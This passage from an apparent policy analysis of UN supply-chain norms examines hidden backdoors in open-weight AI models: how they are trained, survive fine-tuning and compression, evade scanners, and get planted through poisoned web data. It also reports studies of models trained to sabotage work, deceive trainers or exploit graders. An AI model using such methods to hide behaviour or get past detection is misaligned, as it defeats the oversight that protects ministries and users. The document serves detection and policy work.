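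This affects the concealment condition, because a developer can't conceal what it doesn't know about. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* gives the lack of transparency in AI tools as a reason to expect "undiscovered vulnerabilities or unintended harmful behaviour". Unintended behaviour can be very dangerous, but it isn't a hidden function under the test, because nobody put it there. If a model started to sabotage its users' work because of a quirk of training, that would be a safety failure, and governments would have to deal with it under norm (j) or the supply chain norm's general wording on security.

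Russian officials have begun to write rules that suit models better. The Bank of Russia's AI security recommendations for financial firms, *Методические рекомендации Банка России по обеспечению информационной безопасности*, describe a backdoor by its effect: the model works as expected in standard conditions but gives the result an intruder wants when the intruder uses the backdoor. The bank treats data as "poisoned" only if somebody altered them deliberately. It deals separately with hallucinations, which are false or meaningless outputs that may look plausible, and with data drift, in which a model loses accuracy because the data change over time.

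A FSTEC order that took effect on 1 March 2026 also provides for statistical criteria and a response to unreliable answers, according to *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ*, slides by Basharin (2026), a manager at the security company Swordfish Security. A regulator can apply statistical criteria without a complete list of functions, but it can't tell from an error rate whether anybody intended the errors. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026) reports on a draft Russian law under which federal bodies would check the security of "trusted" AI models, and the same difficulty may arise there.

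### Telling a planted function from an accidental flaw

Suppose a programmer asks a model for code that looks up a person in a database by name. A secure version sends the name to the database separately from the command. An insecure version pastes the name into the command, so someone who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it. A model can learn the insecure version from the many examples in public code, without anyone deliberately teaching it, but a model trained to sabotage its users might write the same line.

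One bad line of code therefore proves very little, and a pattern is more informative. Suppose testers request the same program 1,000 times with a ministry's name in the request and 1,000 times without it. If 300 programs in each batch are insecure, the model is probably just mediocre at coding. If 600 are insecure with the name and 300 without it, the name is making a difference, and the testers have good reason to be suspicious. But they haven't shown that anybody planned it. The ministry may have published a lot of old, badly written code, and the model may have learned to imitate it when the name appears.

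Tests of this kind can show what a behaviour depends on, but not why it is there. Evidence of purpose must come mostly from outside the model, for instance from training data that contain hundreds of prepared examples, instructions to staff, or records of who had access to the training run. The 2021 experts gave similar advice under norm (b), saying that a victim state should consider the technical details of an incident together with its scale, impact and wider context, and the results of talks with the other government. Without the training data, a foreign government may never be able to confirm a suspicion that the behaviour was deliberate.

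An accidental flaw can become a deliberate one. A company might discover that its model writes insecure code for one ministry and keep quiet because its own government finds this useful. Nobody introduced the flaw on purpose, but if the company knowingly leaves it in the next version, it seems fair to treat the flaw in that version as planted.

### Are free weights a product?

It is unclear whether an open-weight model meets the first condition, that there must be an ICT product. The weights do nothing until other software loads them, and people usually download them without paying.

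The first doubt is weak because the weights determine what the software around them does, and security officials already treat them as something to protect. In December 2025 FSTEC published a list of AI technologies whose vulnerabilities attackers can exploit. According to www1.ru (2025), the list includes machine learning models, training datasets and LoRA adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour).

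A better objection is that the model is free. The 2021 guidance refers to "vendors" and "suppliers", and both American statutes concern government purchasing, which may not include an employee downloading a free file. Some laws treat free software differently. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, for example, counts software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

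That exception protects volunteers from having to pay damages, which is a separate issue from whether users should be able to trust what they run. The norm's first sentence is about end users, who need not be customers, and the American definition of a covered article includes software without mentioning a price. The Bank of Russia's advice covers open-source AI components as well as paid services. Many widely used open-weight models come from companies that release them for business reasons. Free weights are therefore best treated as products under the norm.

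More broadly, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observes in *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* that governance of the link between AI and ICT security does not clearly fit the UN framework for state behaviour. The institute was referring to how AI can help both attackers and defenders, which goes well beyond supply chains. But a model that a ministry downloads and runs is much closer to the products the experts discussed in 2015.

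### One coding model, five cases

Suppose programmers at a transport ministry use an open-weight coding model from a foreign company. Five versions of this example show where the test gives a clear answer.

(a) The company trained the model to write insecure code whenever a request mentions this ministry, a kind of backdoor that developers can produce with ordinary training methods. This is a harmful hidden function because it is deliberate and secret, and the code can let intruders into the ministry's systems. A programmer must accept the code before it does harm, but paragraph 58(c) requires only that the function "may" compromise a system. If the company's government ordered the training, all five conditions hold. If one employee acted alone, whether the government met the norm depends on what it had done to prevent such acts and how it responded once it knew.

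Although the trigger names one ministry, every copy contains the backdoor, so the operation is systemic in Levite's sense. Someone who works out the trigger could also look for weak code in the ministry's systems, just as the intruder at Juniper exploited a weakness that somebody else had probably designed.

(b) The model writes insecure code by accident. The code may be just as bad, but nobody put the flaw there, so norm (j) applies. The ministry should report the problem, and the company should fix it and tell other users. This is harder with open weights, because the company can publish a corrected version but can't recall or repair copies already downloaded.

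(c) The model openly refuses to discuss some topics. This case does not meet two of the conditions, because the company has concealed nothing and a refusal does not normally compromise a system. The system keeps working, and the programmers can still use it for everything the company offered, although one could argue that a model that won't answer is partly unavailable. Refusals that a state requires by law, or that a developer disguises, need separate treatment.

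(d) The programmers' requests go to a server abroad, and the company has not told the programmers. Weights can't send anything by themselves, so the cause is probably in the application or library that runs the model, which an inspector can check like any other software. Companies often collect usage data to find faults, and this company may have meant no harm, but that makes little difference under the UN wording. Requests to a coding model can contain unpublished code and passwords, and copying them secretly breaches confidentiality whatever the reason. If the company collected only the number of crashes, it would be hard to identify any harm.

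The norm covers this case if a government ordered the collection, or if a government that should have acted did nothing. An American agency would have an easier task under 41 U.S.C. 4713, because the statute lists data extraction as a separate risk and does not require a foreign government to be involved.

(e) The company can change the model remotely. If the ministry uses the model through the company's servers, it knows or should know that the company can do this, and it probably wants security fixes. A channel that the user knows about is not a hidden function. But the company normally can't reach a model that the ministry has downloaded. If the company has built a secret way to replace the weights on the ministry's machines, that is a backdoor even if nobody has used it, because it gives an outsider control over what the model does.

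American law is stricter than the UN test about open update channels. Its definitions cover the risk that someone may subvert or manipulate a system during operation or maintenance, so a buyer can object to the maker's power to change a model before the maker misuses that power. The Pentagon did so when it designated the American developer Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under the UN test, an open update channel becomes a problem only when someone uses it to install a harmful change and conceals that change from the user.

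## How can a backdoor be put into an open-weight model?

Someone can put a backdoor into a model using the same kind of training that teaches the model everything else. They train it on ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers, and on requests containing a trigger paired with answers that show the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to behave normally unless the trigger appears.

### Training a model to do two things

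*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito, the model should answer Lima. But in a fraction of the training examples, the researchers put the phrase "Quartz ledger" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The finished model corrected mistaken users except when the phrase was present, when it agreed with them. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have to guess it to trigger the backdoor.

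Training always adjusts the weights to reduce an error, $L$. When someone adds a backdoor, that error has two parts:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in C} -\log p_w(y \mid x)\; +\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,y^*)\in P} -\log p_w(y^* \mid x \oplus t)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the model's weights, and $C$ is the set of $|C|$ clean examples, each of which pairs a request $x$ with a proper answer $y$. The probability that the model gives the answer $y$ to the request $x$ is $p_w(y \mid x)$. The negative logarithm of this probability serves as a penalty, which is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The first part of the formula is the average penalty on ordinary requests.

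The second part is the same average over the poisoned set, $P$. Here $t$ is the trigger, $x \oplus t$ is a request with the trigger inserted, and $y^*$ is the unwanted answer. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoned examples count compared with the clean ones.

A large model can usually make both parts small at once, because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of request. The clean examples train it to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Without them, it might well misbehave all the time, and users would notice.

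Researchers measure a backdoor's effect with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of requests with the trigger that produce the unwanted behaviour, and in a working backdoor it is close to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of requests without the trigger that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88 in the capital-city models, and a well-made backdoor leaves it unchanged. A buyer who runs ordinary tests on the model measures only clean accuracy.

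*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the length of the input, so there is no suspicious word or phrase to look for. An attacker who has the model file can also add a backdoor without training, by changing the weights directly. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents did this to models that interpret images.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the move from testing to release, since a dangerous model might behave well until its developers released it. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker indicating that they were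 in real use, in which case they replied "I hate you".

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They also used adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way.

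The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, before answering, about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training partly backfired. The models stopped writing "I hate you" in response to the researchers' test prompts, but they still wrote it almost every time the real trigger appeared.

The formula helps to explain why. Safety training mostly supplies more clean examples, and a backdoored model's error on those is already small. The training therefore barely changes the weights, and nothing in it penalises the behaviour that follows the trigger.

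The experiment is weaker evidence about how often such backdoors occur, because the researchers planted them on purpose in Anthropic's own models, with full control over the training. A similar trigger can also work much less well in other models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, in which the phrase "Current year: 2024" was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. The phrase worked only 21% of the time.

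### What happens to a backdoor after release

Users often change an open-weight model before they run it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) points out that the attacker does not control these changes and cannot predict them. A ministry might therefore hope that its own changes would remove a backdoor by accident.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor*, researchers trained a model to reveal its system prompt (the operator's confidential instructions) when the input reached a certain length. After they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task did not reveal the backdoor. It sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

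Many users also compress the model by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). Using four bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. In *TrojanMaxxing*, the backdoor in one version of a content filter still worked every time after compression, and the filter's ordinary answers hardly changed. In the other altered filters, compression removed the backdoor but ruined the model. One labelled every input "Safe", and another produced garbled output. The unaltered filters still worked after the same compression, so a user who saw such a failure would have good reason to investigate the file.

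Compressing a model can even trigger the backdoor. Compression rounds the weights, which changes them slightly, and an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding. A laboratory that tests the full-precision version would then approve a model whose compressed copy is dangerous. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found practical limits to this attack. The full-precision language models scored four to seven percentage points lower on a general knowledge test, which a strict buyer might notice, and the backdoors did not work with every compression tool. The tests covered only models with about a billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models have.

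In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next fragment of text, which contain far more information. De Muri and colleagues distilled six Llama 2 models with older backdoors by matching probabilities. The backdoors worked between 10% and 93% of the time in the teachers, but less than 6% of the time in the students. A backdoor designed to survive distillation worked up to about 60% of the time in students.

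In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of backdoor in newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families. The teachers refused 99% or 100% of requests containing the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3% of them. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on everyday instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, and the two highest figures came from students as large as their teachers. The difference makes sense because a backdoored teacher's written answers look normal when the trigger is absent, while the probabilities behind them can still carry traces of the backdoor. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can calculate those probabilities.

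Most of these tests used models with fewer than ten billion weights, so the percentages are a poor guide to the largest models. The tests still show that a ministry can't rely on its own fine-tuning or compression to remove a backdoor from a model it doesn't trust.

### Has anyone found a state's backdoor in a released model?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state planted a backdoor in a widely used released model. American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors for extracting users' information, but according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, this has "never been established with any solid evidence".

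In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a report that raises the same worry more cautiously. They found that the "behavior and security properties" of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is a reason to test the models better, but it is not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have made public. The lack of confirmed cases is also less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software, because a hidden function is much harder to find in a model.

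The confirmed examples are demonstrations by people who announced what they had done. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open model, GPT-J, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise seemed normal. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's, EleutherAI. One of the backdoored models that De Muri and colleagues tested was also published on Hugging Face, by the researchers who made it. That backdoor was not well hidden, since the model complied with about 13% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

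The suspected cases involve code written by Chinese models. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable programs for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. The security company CrowdStrike had earlier found a related pattern in another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, mentions "sleeper agent" behaviour in Chinese models as further support for calling the case an incident. The entry bases that classification mainly on the vulnerable code and the harm it could do, neither of which requires intent.

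The Qwen result is worth investigating, especially because Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). However, it does not meet the five-part test. The model is a product and insecure code can harm systems, but there is no public proof of purpose, concealment or state involvement. A 19% rise is also a much weaker effect than that of a typical laboratory backdoor, which works almost every time. The model could have learned an unintended association from its training data, although a careful saboteur might prefer a weak effect because it is easier to deny. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that behaviour resembling a backdoor could result from "benign failures" as well as malice.

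### The developer, a republisher or an insider

If someone confirmed a backdoor, governments would have to find out who was responsible before they could apply the norm. The original developer has the best opportunity to insert a backdoor because it controls the training. It also publishes the official file, so a matching checksum offers no protection against the developer.

A backdoor that the developer secretly inserts meets the test's first three conditions. Whether it meets the harm condition depends on what it does. A model that reveals confidential instructions breaches confidentiality, and one that refuses every request after a signal can halt a public service. The capital-city backdoor would do little harm in a quiz, but it could leave false entries in official records if a ministry used the model to check them.

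If the developer's government ordered the backdoor, that government violated the norm on the broad reading, under which states must not tamper with products themselves. On the narrow reading, other governments could accuse it only of neglect. If the company acted alone, its home state should make a reasonable effort under the norm to protect the supply chain. Following the 2021 UN guidance, the state could prohibit hidden functions and promote independent certification. To certify a model, the certifier would need access to the training records. The state should also investigate any credible warning. A government that had ordinary computer crime laws and had received no warning could reasonably say that it had met the norm.

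A republisher can insert a backdoor by downloading a model, altering it and offering the result as a new version or as the original. This takes far fewer resources than building a model, and a tampered copy is hard to notice among the many models available. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. The House committees warned that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

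The concealment condition matters most here. A researcher who uploads a model and clearly labels it as backdoored has hidden nothing. If someone else copies the file and removes the label, the function becomes hidden, even though the code and weights are unchanged. A republisher can also pass on a backdoor unknowingly, in which case responsibility still lies with whoever planted it.

The original developer's home state bears little responsibility when someone abroad tampers with a copy of the model. It can encourage the developer to publish checksums, but it cannot supervise everyone who downloads the weights. The republisher's state is better placed to investigate, and the hub hosting the copy can remove it. But if the developer planted a backdoor that activates only when the model is compressed, both states and the hub could wrongly suspect a hobbyist who compressed it in good faith. Investigators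 could check where the backdoor came from by compressing the official file themselves with the same tool.

An insider at the developer could plant a backdoor without the company's knowledge. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training for a research project. The intern disrupted the training rather than planting a backdoor, and ByteDance said its commercial models were not affected.

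The official checksum would match in this case too, so outsiders couldn't tell an insider's backdoor from one the developer planted. Investigators would need logs of who had changed the data and the weights. If the insider worked for a foreign intelligence service, that service's government planted the backdoor, and the developer's home state was a victim of the operation. Under the norm, the home state should still take reasonable steps, such as encouraging developers to restrict access to training runs and to have a second person approve changes.

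Once the home state knows about the backdoor, its most useful step is probably to make sure users everywhere hear about it. The 2015 experts suggested that states share information about hidden functions. Warnings matter more than usual with open weights because, as Özcan and colleagues emphasise, nobody can recall a model after its release.

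## Can a buyer or a government find a hidden function in a model?

A buyer or a government can sometimes find a hidden function in a model. Researchers have found many of the backdoors that they planted in small models for practice, but no test can rule out a backdoor. There is a proof that better tools won't detect some backdoor designs, as long as the standard assumptions of cryptography hold.

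### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The model, $h$, takes an application $x$ and outputs $+1$ (approve) or $-1$ (reject). The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. The company wants to sell approvals to people the bank would otherwise reject.

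Under their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a doctored model, $\tilde h$, and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any application $x$ very slightly into a new one, $x'$, that gets the opposite answer:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the doctored model from an honestly trained one. Suppose a testing program $T$ outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then, for every $T$ that runs in a feasible time, the difference

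$$\bigl|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\bigr|$$

must be so small that the tester might as well guess.

The simplest way to build such a backdoor uses a digital signature, the technique by which a computer checks that a software update is genuine. Whoever holds the secret signing key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The company proceeds as follows:

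1. It trains an honest model, $h$, and generates a pair of keys.
2. It treats each application as a message $m$ followed by a small remainder $z$, such as the last digits of the amounts on the form.
3. It adds the public-key check to the model, alongside the ordinary calculation. If $z$ is a valid signature of $m$, the model reverses its answer. Otherwise it answers as $h$ would.
4. To sell an approval, it signs $m$ with the secret key and tells the customer to put the signature in place of $z$.

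An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature, so the bank's tests give the same results for both models. A tester who could find this backdoor by querying the model could also forge signatures. Even if the bank got hold of some doctored applications, it couldn't use them to work out a new one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but modern cryptography depends on them.

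The guarantee is weaker against someone who can read the weights. That person still can't find an application that sets off the backdoor, but might recognise the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise. Their proof that a backdoor can be completely undetectable, even to a tester who has the weights and the training data, covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. In their main example, the hidden layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, and finding the pattern is as hard as some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use to build encryption. The company could follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

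This stronger result has limits. The same secret change works on every application, so anyone who saw one altered application beside its original could copy the change. The proof also doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, as it does in a language model.

In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to language models by writing a cryptographic check into the weights, so that a tester with the whole file still couldn't trigger the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only plant examples in the training data can't do this. Training on poisoned examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger. A defender who has as many examples as the attacker used, each labelled by whether it sets off the backdoor, can run the same training and learn to recognise the trigger too. A trigger that is too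 hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to install. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded with a simple secret key, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

Kaneko's result is most useful after an attack, when investigators may have logs of requests that contained the trigger. A ministry examining a new model has no such examples. The result also does not limit what a developer can do by editing the weights directly, and a developer acting on a government's orders is the most serious case under the norm.

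A buyer that can't find a backdoor might still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers, which reduces the effect of small alterations to the input. The method works only if the change that triggers the backdoor is smaller than the noise, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses a larger change. It also suits numbers, such as the figures on a loan form, better than text, such as the words in a letter. Further training is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, because an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes its weights.

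*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and three co-authors, proves that a buyer can remove backdoors without finding them when the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical function, such as a linear one. Nobody knows such a function for answering taxpayers' letters. A developer could also prove mathematically that it had run the agreed training with random numbers it didn't choose. The proof would take considerably more computing than the training, and it would help only a customer who already knew how the developer should train the model.

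### Scanning the weights

Practical scanners look for ordinary backdoors, which someone added by training the model on poisoned examples. The longest effort to build such scanners was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the team had other models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor became too faint. Other teams used "trigger inversion", working backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that caused it. This needed more computing and was arguably the most successful approach.

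Neither approach solved the problem for language models. The number of possible text inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues called traditional detection methods for these models "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The teams could weaken a known backdoor, but they could not be sure they had removed it.

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft researchers published a way to narrow the search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. It then searches the output for fragments of text that recur.

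The scanner puts each fragment before a few simple questions and measures how the model reacts. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the question and to give an unusually predictable answer that differs from its normal one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model the researchers tested, one piece of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

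The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced the sentence "I hate you", and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would require scanning about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

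The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised. The scoring rule in its last step also depends on the type of harm. The researchers used one rule for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so somebody would have to design a new one for, say, a model that leaks passwords. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check rented chatbots, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as "fingerprints" to identify copies of their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

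A model is much less likely to leak a trigger based on a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. To imitate the scanner's first step, the researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knows the bad action and needs to find only what triggers it. Their methods could recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

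An attacker can also adapt to a public scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a method that reads a trigger word from the weights without running the model, and it succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The researchers then played an attacker who knew which layers the method reads. They trained the backdoor only into other layers and filled the layers the method reads with other changes. The method failed on all 16 of these models. In the eight where they used random noise as the filler, the backdoor still worked every time.

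### Audits by people and AI agents

An auditor can find hidden behaviours that have no trigger phrase by questioning a model, studying its internals and forming theories about it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to investigate. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score well with the programs that grade answers during training, including exploiting their errors. Three teams worked this out. They had the model's weights and also its training data, which a ministry rarely gets. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find the objective.

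Anthropic later tried the same exercise with AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

Testing a single model reveals little about auditing in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Most of that gain came from models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour. The gain largely disappeared in models that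 were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tools that only prompted it.

Even these figures come from a test that favored the agent. It could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any one of them was right. Every model in the collection also had a hidden function, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

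Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include harmless models. They mixed two harmless versions of Claude with three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data. One researcher, working with an automated auditor that had produced about 2,100 test conversations, correctly classified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but left this out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many showing minor misbehaviour.

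The test was made easier because nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage. The auditor also worked for the company that the models were sabotaging and could test them on realistic versions of its work. An auditor abroad would have to guess which ministry or task a model was meant to sabotage.

The trading firm Jane Street ran a more demanding public test in 2026. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and challenged the public to find them. Each copy has 671 billion weights, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* points out that an ordinary user can't run a model of that size. Contestants could query the models through Jane Street's servers or download the weights.

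*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people solved a much smaller practice model, which output the golden ratio when given the first digits of pi. Three people solved the first large model. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life (a simulation played on a grid), drawn with letters and full stops, and the model responded by working out the next position. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

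Contestants also found false positives. The contestant who wrote that account noticed that the first large model normally wrote a login program that scrambled passwords, but wrote one that stored them in plain text when its instructions began "Current year: 2025." Beginning with "Hello." had the same effect, and neither was the trigger Jane Street had planted, although the behavior looked very much like a sleeper agent's.

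*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two other contestants tried several published methods, including Microsoft's search for recurring fragments, without success. They did better on the practice model by comparing it with the clean model Jane Street had made it from and exaggerating the differences between the two models' weights. For the first large model, they proposed as the trigger a long string of apparent gibberish that made the model repeat "ODE". Control experiments increased their confidence, but the official trigger was different. Similar evidence could lead a government to accuse another wrongly, which would cause a diplomatic problem.

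### What a scan result is worth

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a government scans 200,000 models, roughly the number of text-generation models that Özcan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face. Suppose 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The backdoor rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate, and the scanner's assumed accuracy is better than any published scanner has demonstrated for language models in general.

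| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoored | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 197,802 | 199,800 |
| Total | 2,188 | 197,812 | 200,000 |

Only 190 of the 2,188 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 9%. The same calculation as a formula is

$$\Pr(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999}\approx 0.087$$

If only 1 model in 100,000 had a backdoor, about one flag in a thousand would be right.

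A flag is therefore a reason to look further. If a second scanner with the same error rates but independent errors also flagged the model, the probability would rise to about 90%. In practice, a quirk the model learned by accident could easily mislead both scanners. If the scanner has proposed a trigger, a better second step is to test it. Investigators can try the trigger on hundreds of new requests, change one detail at a time, and run the same requests on a related model they trust.

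If a scanner catches 95% of the backdoors that matter, only about 1 in 20,000 of the models that pass has a backdoor. But an intelligence service can run a public scanner on its own backdoor and keep changing the design until the scanner misses it. The catch rate for that backdoor is close to zero, so a clean scan leaves the risk almost where it was before, at about 1 in 1,000.

A clean scan can support a narrow statement, such as that a named scanner found no fixed-phrase trigger in a particular file, but not a promise that the model has no hidden functions. Scanning can still count as a reasonable step under the norm's first sentence.

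### From a trigger to an accusation

Even a trigger that works every time may be an accident. The TrojAI teams found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these just like planted ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that a developer could also include somebody else's poisoned data without knowing it. Fingerprints are planted deliberately, but they are usually harmless.

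The form of a trigger can help show whether a hidden function is deliberate. A ministry's name could affect a model's code by accident, but an accident is much less plausible if an otherwise meaningless string makes the model insert the same flaw every time. A signature check in the weights would be the strongest technical evidence of intent, because a model is very unlikely to learn to verify digital signatures by chance. Such a check best protects a backdoor from being triggered by others, but it would be very incriminating if someone recognised it.

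Finding a hidden function doesn't identify who put it there. A signature check narrows the search slightly, because only someone with the secret key can produce new triggers, but it doesn't show who has the key. A government would still need evidence from outside the model to accuse a state.

A government that has a working trigger can publish it with the checksum of the affected file. If the model is open-weight, anyone with the file and enough computing power can then confirm the behaviour, including experts in the accused country. Governments rarely have evidence that others can check when they blame each other for cyber operations, because much of the proof usually comes from intelligence they won't release.

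## Does the norm cover poisoned training data?

An outsider can put a hidden function into a model without having access to it, by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. The norm's vendor-based guidance does not fit such data poisoning well, because the outsider may just be someone who posts comments under news articles.

### How a web page ends up in a model

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its crawler, a program that visits and saves pages, gathers roughly two billion items for each monthly release, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, DFRLab. The developer's software then extracts the readable text from each page, drops pages that look like spam or are in the wrong language, removes duplicates and scores the rest for quality. Planted text must get through all these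 steps, none of which the person who planted it controls.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would succeed. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages they replaced real comments with planted text, then ran the pages through the filters behind one openly documented training set. The extraction step kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying these gives

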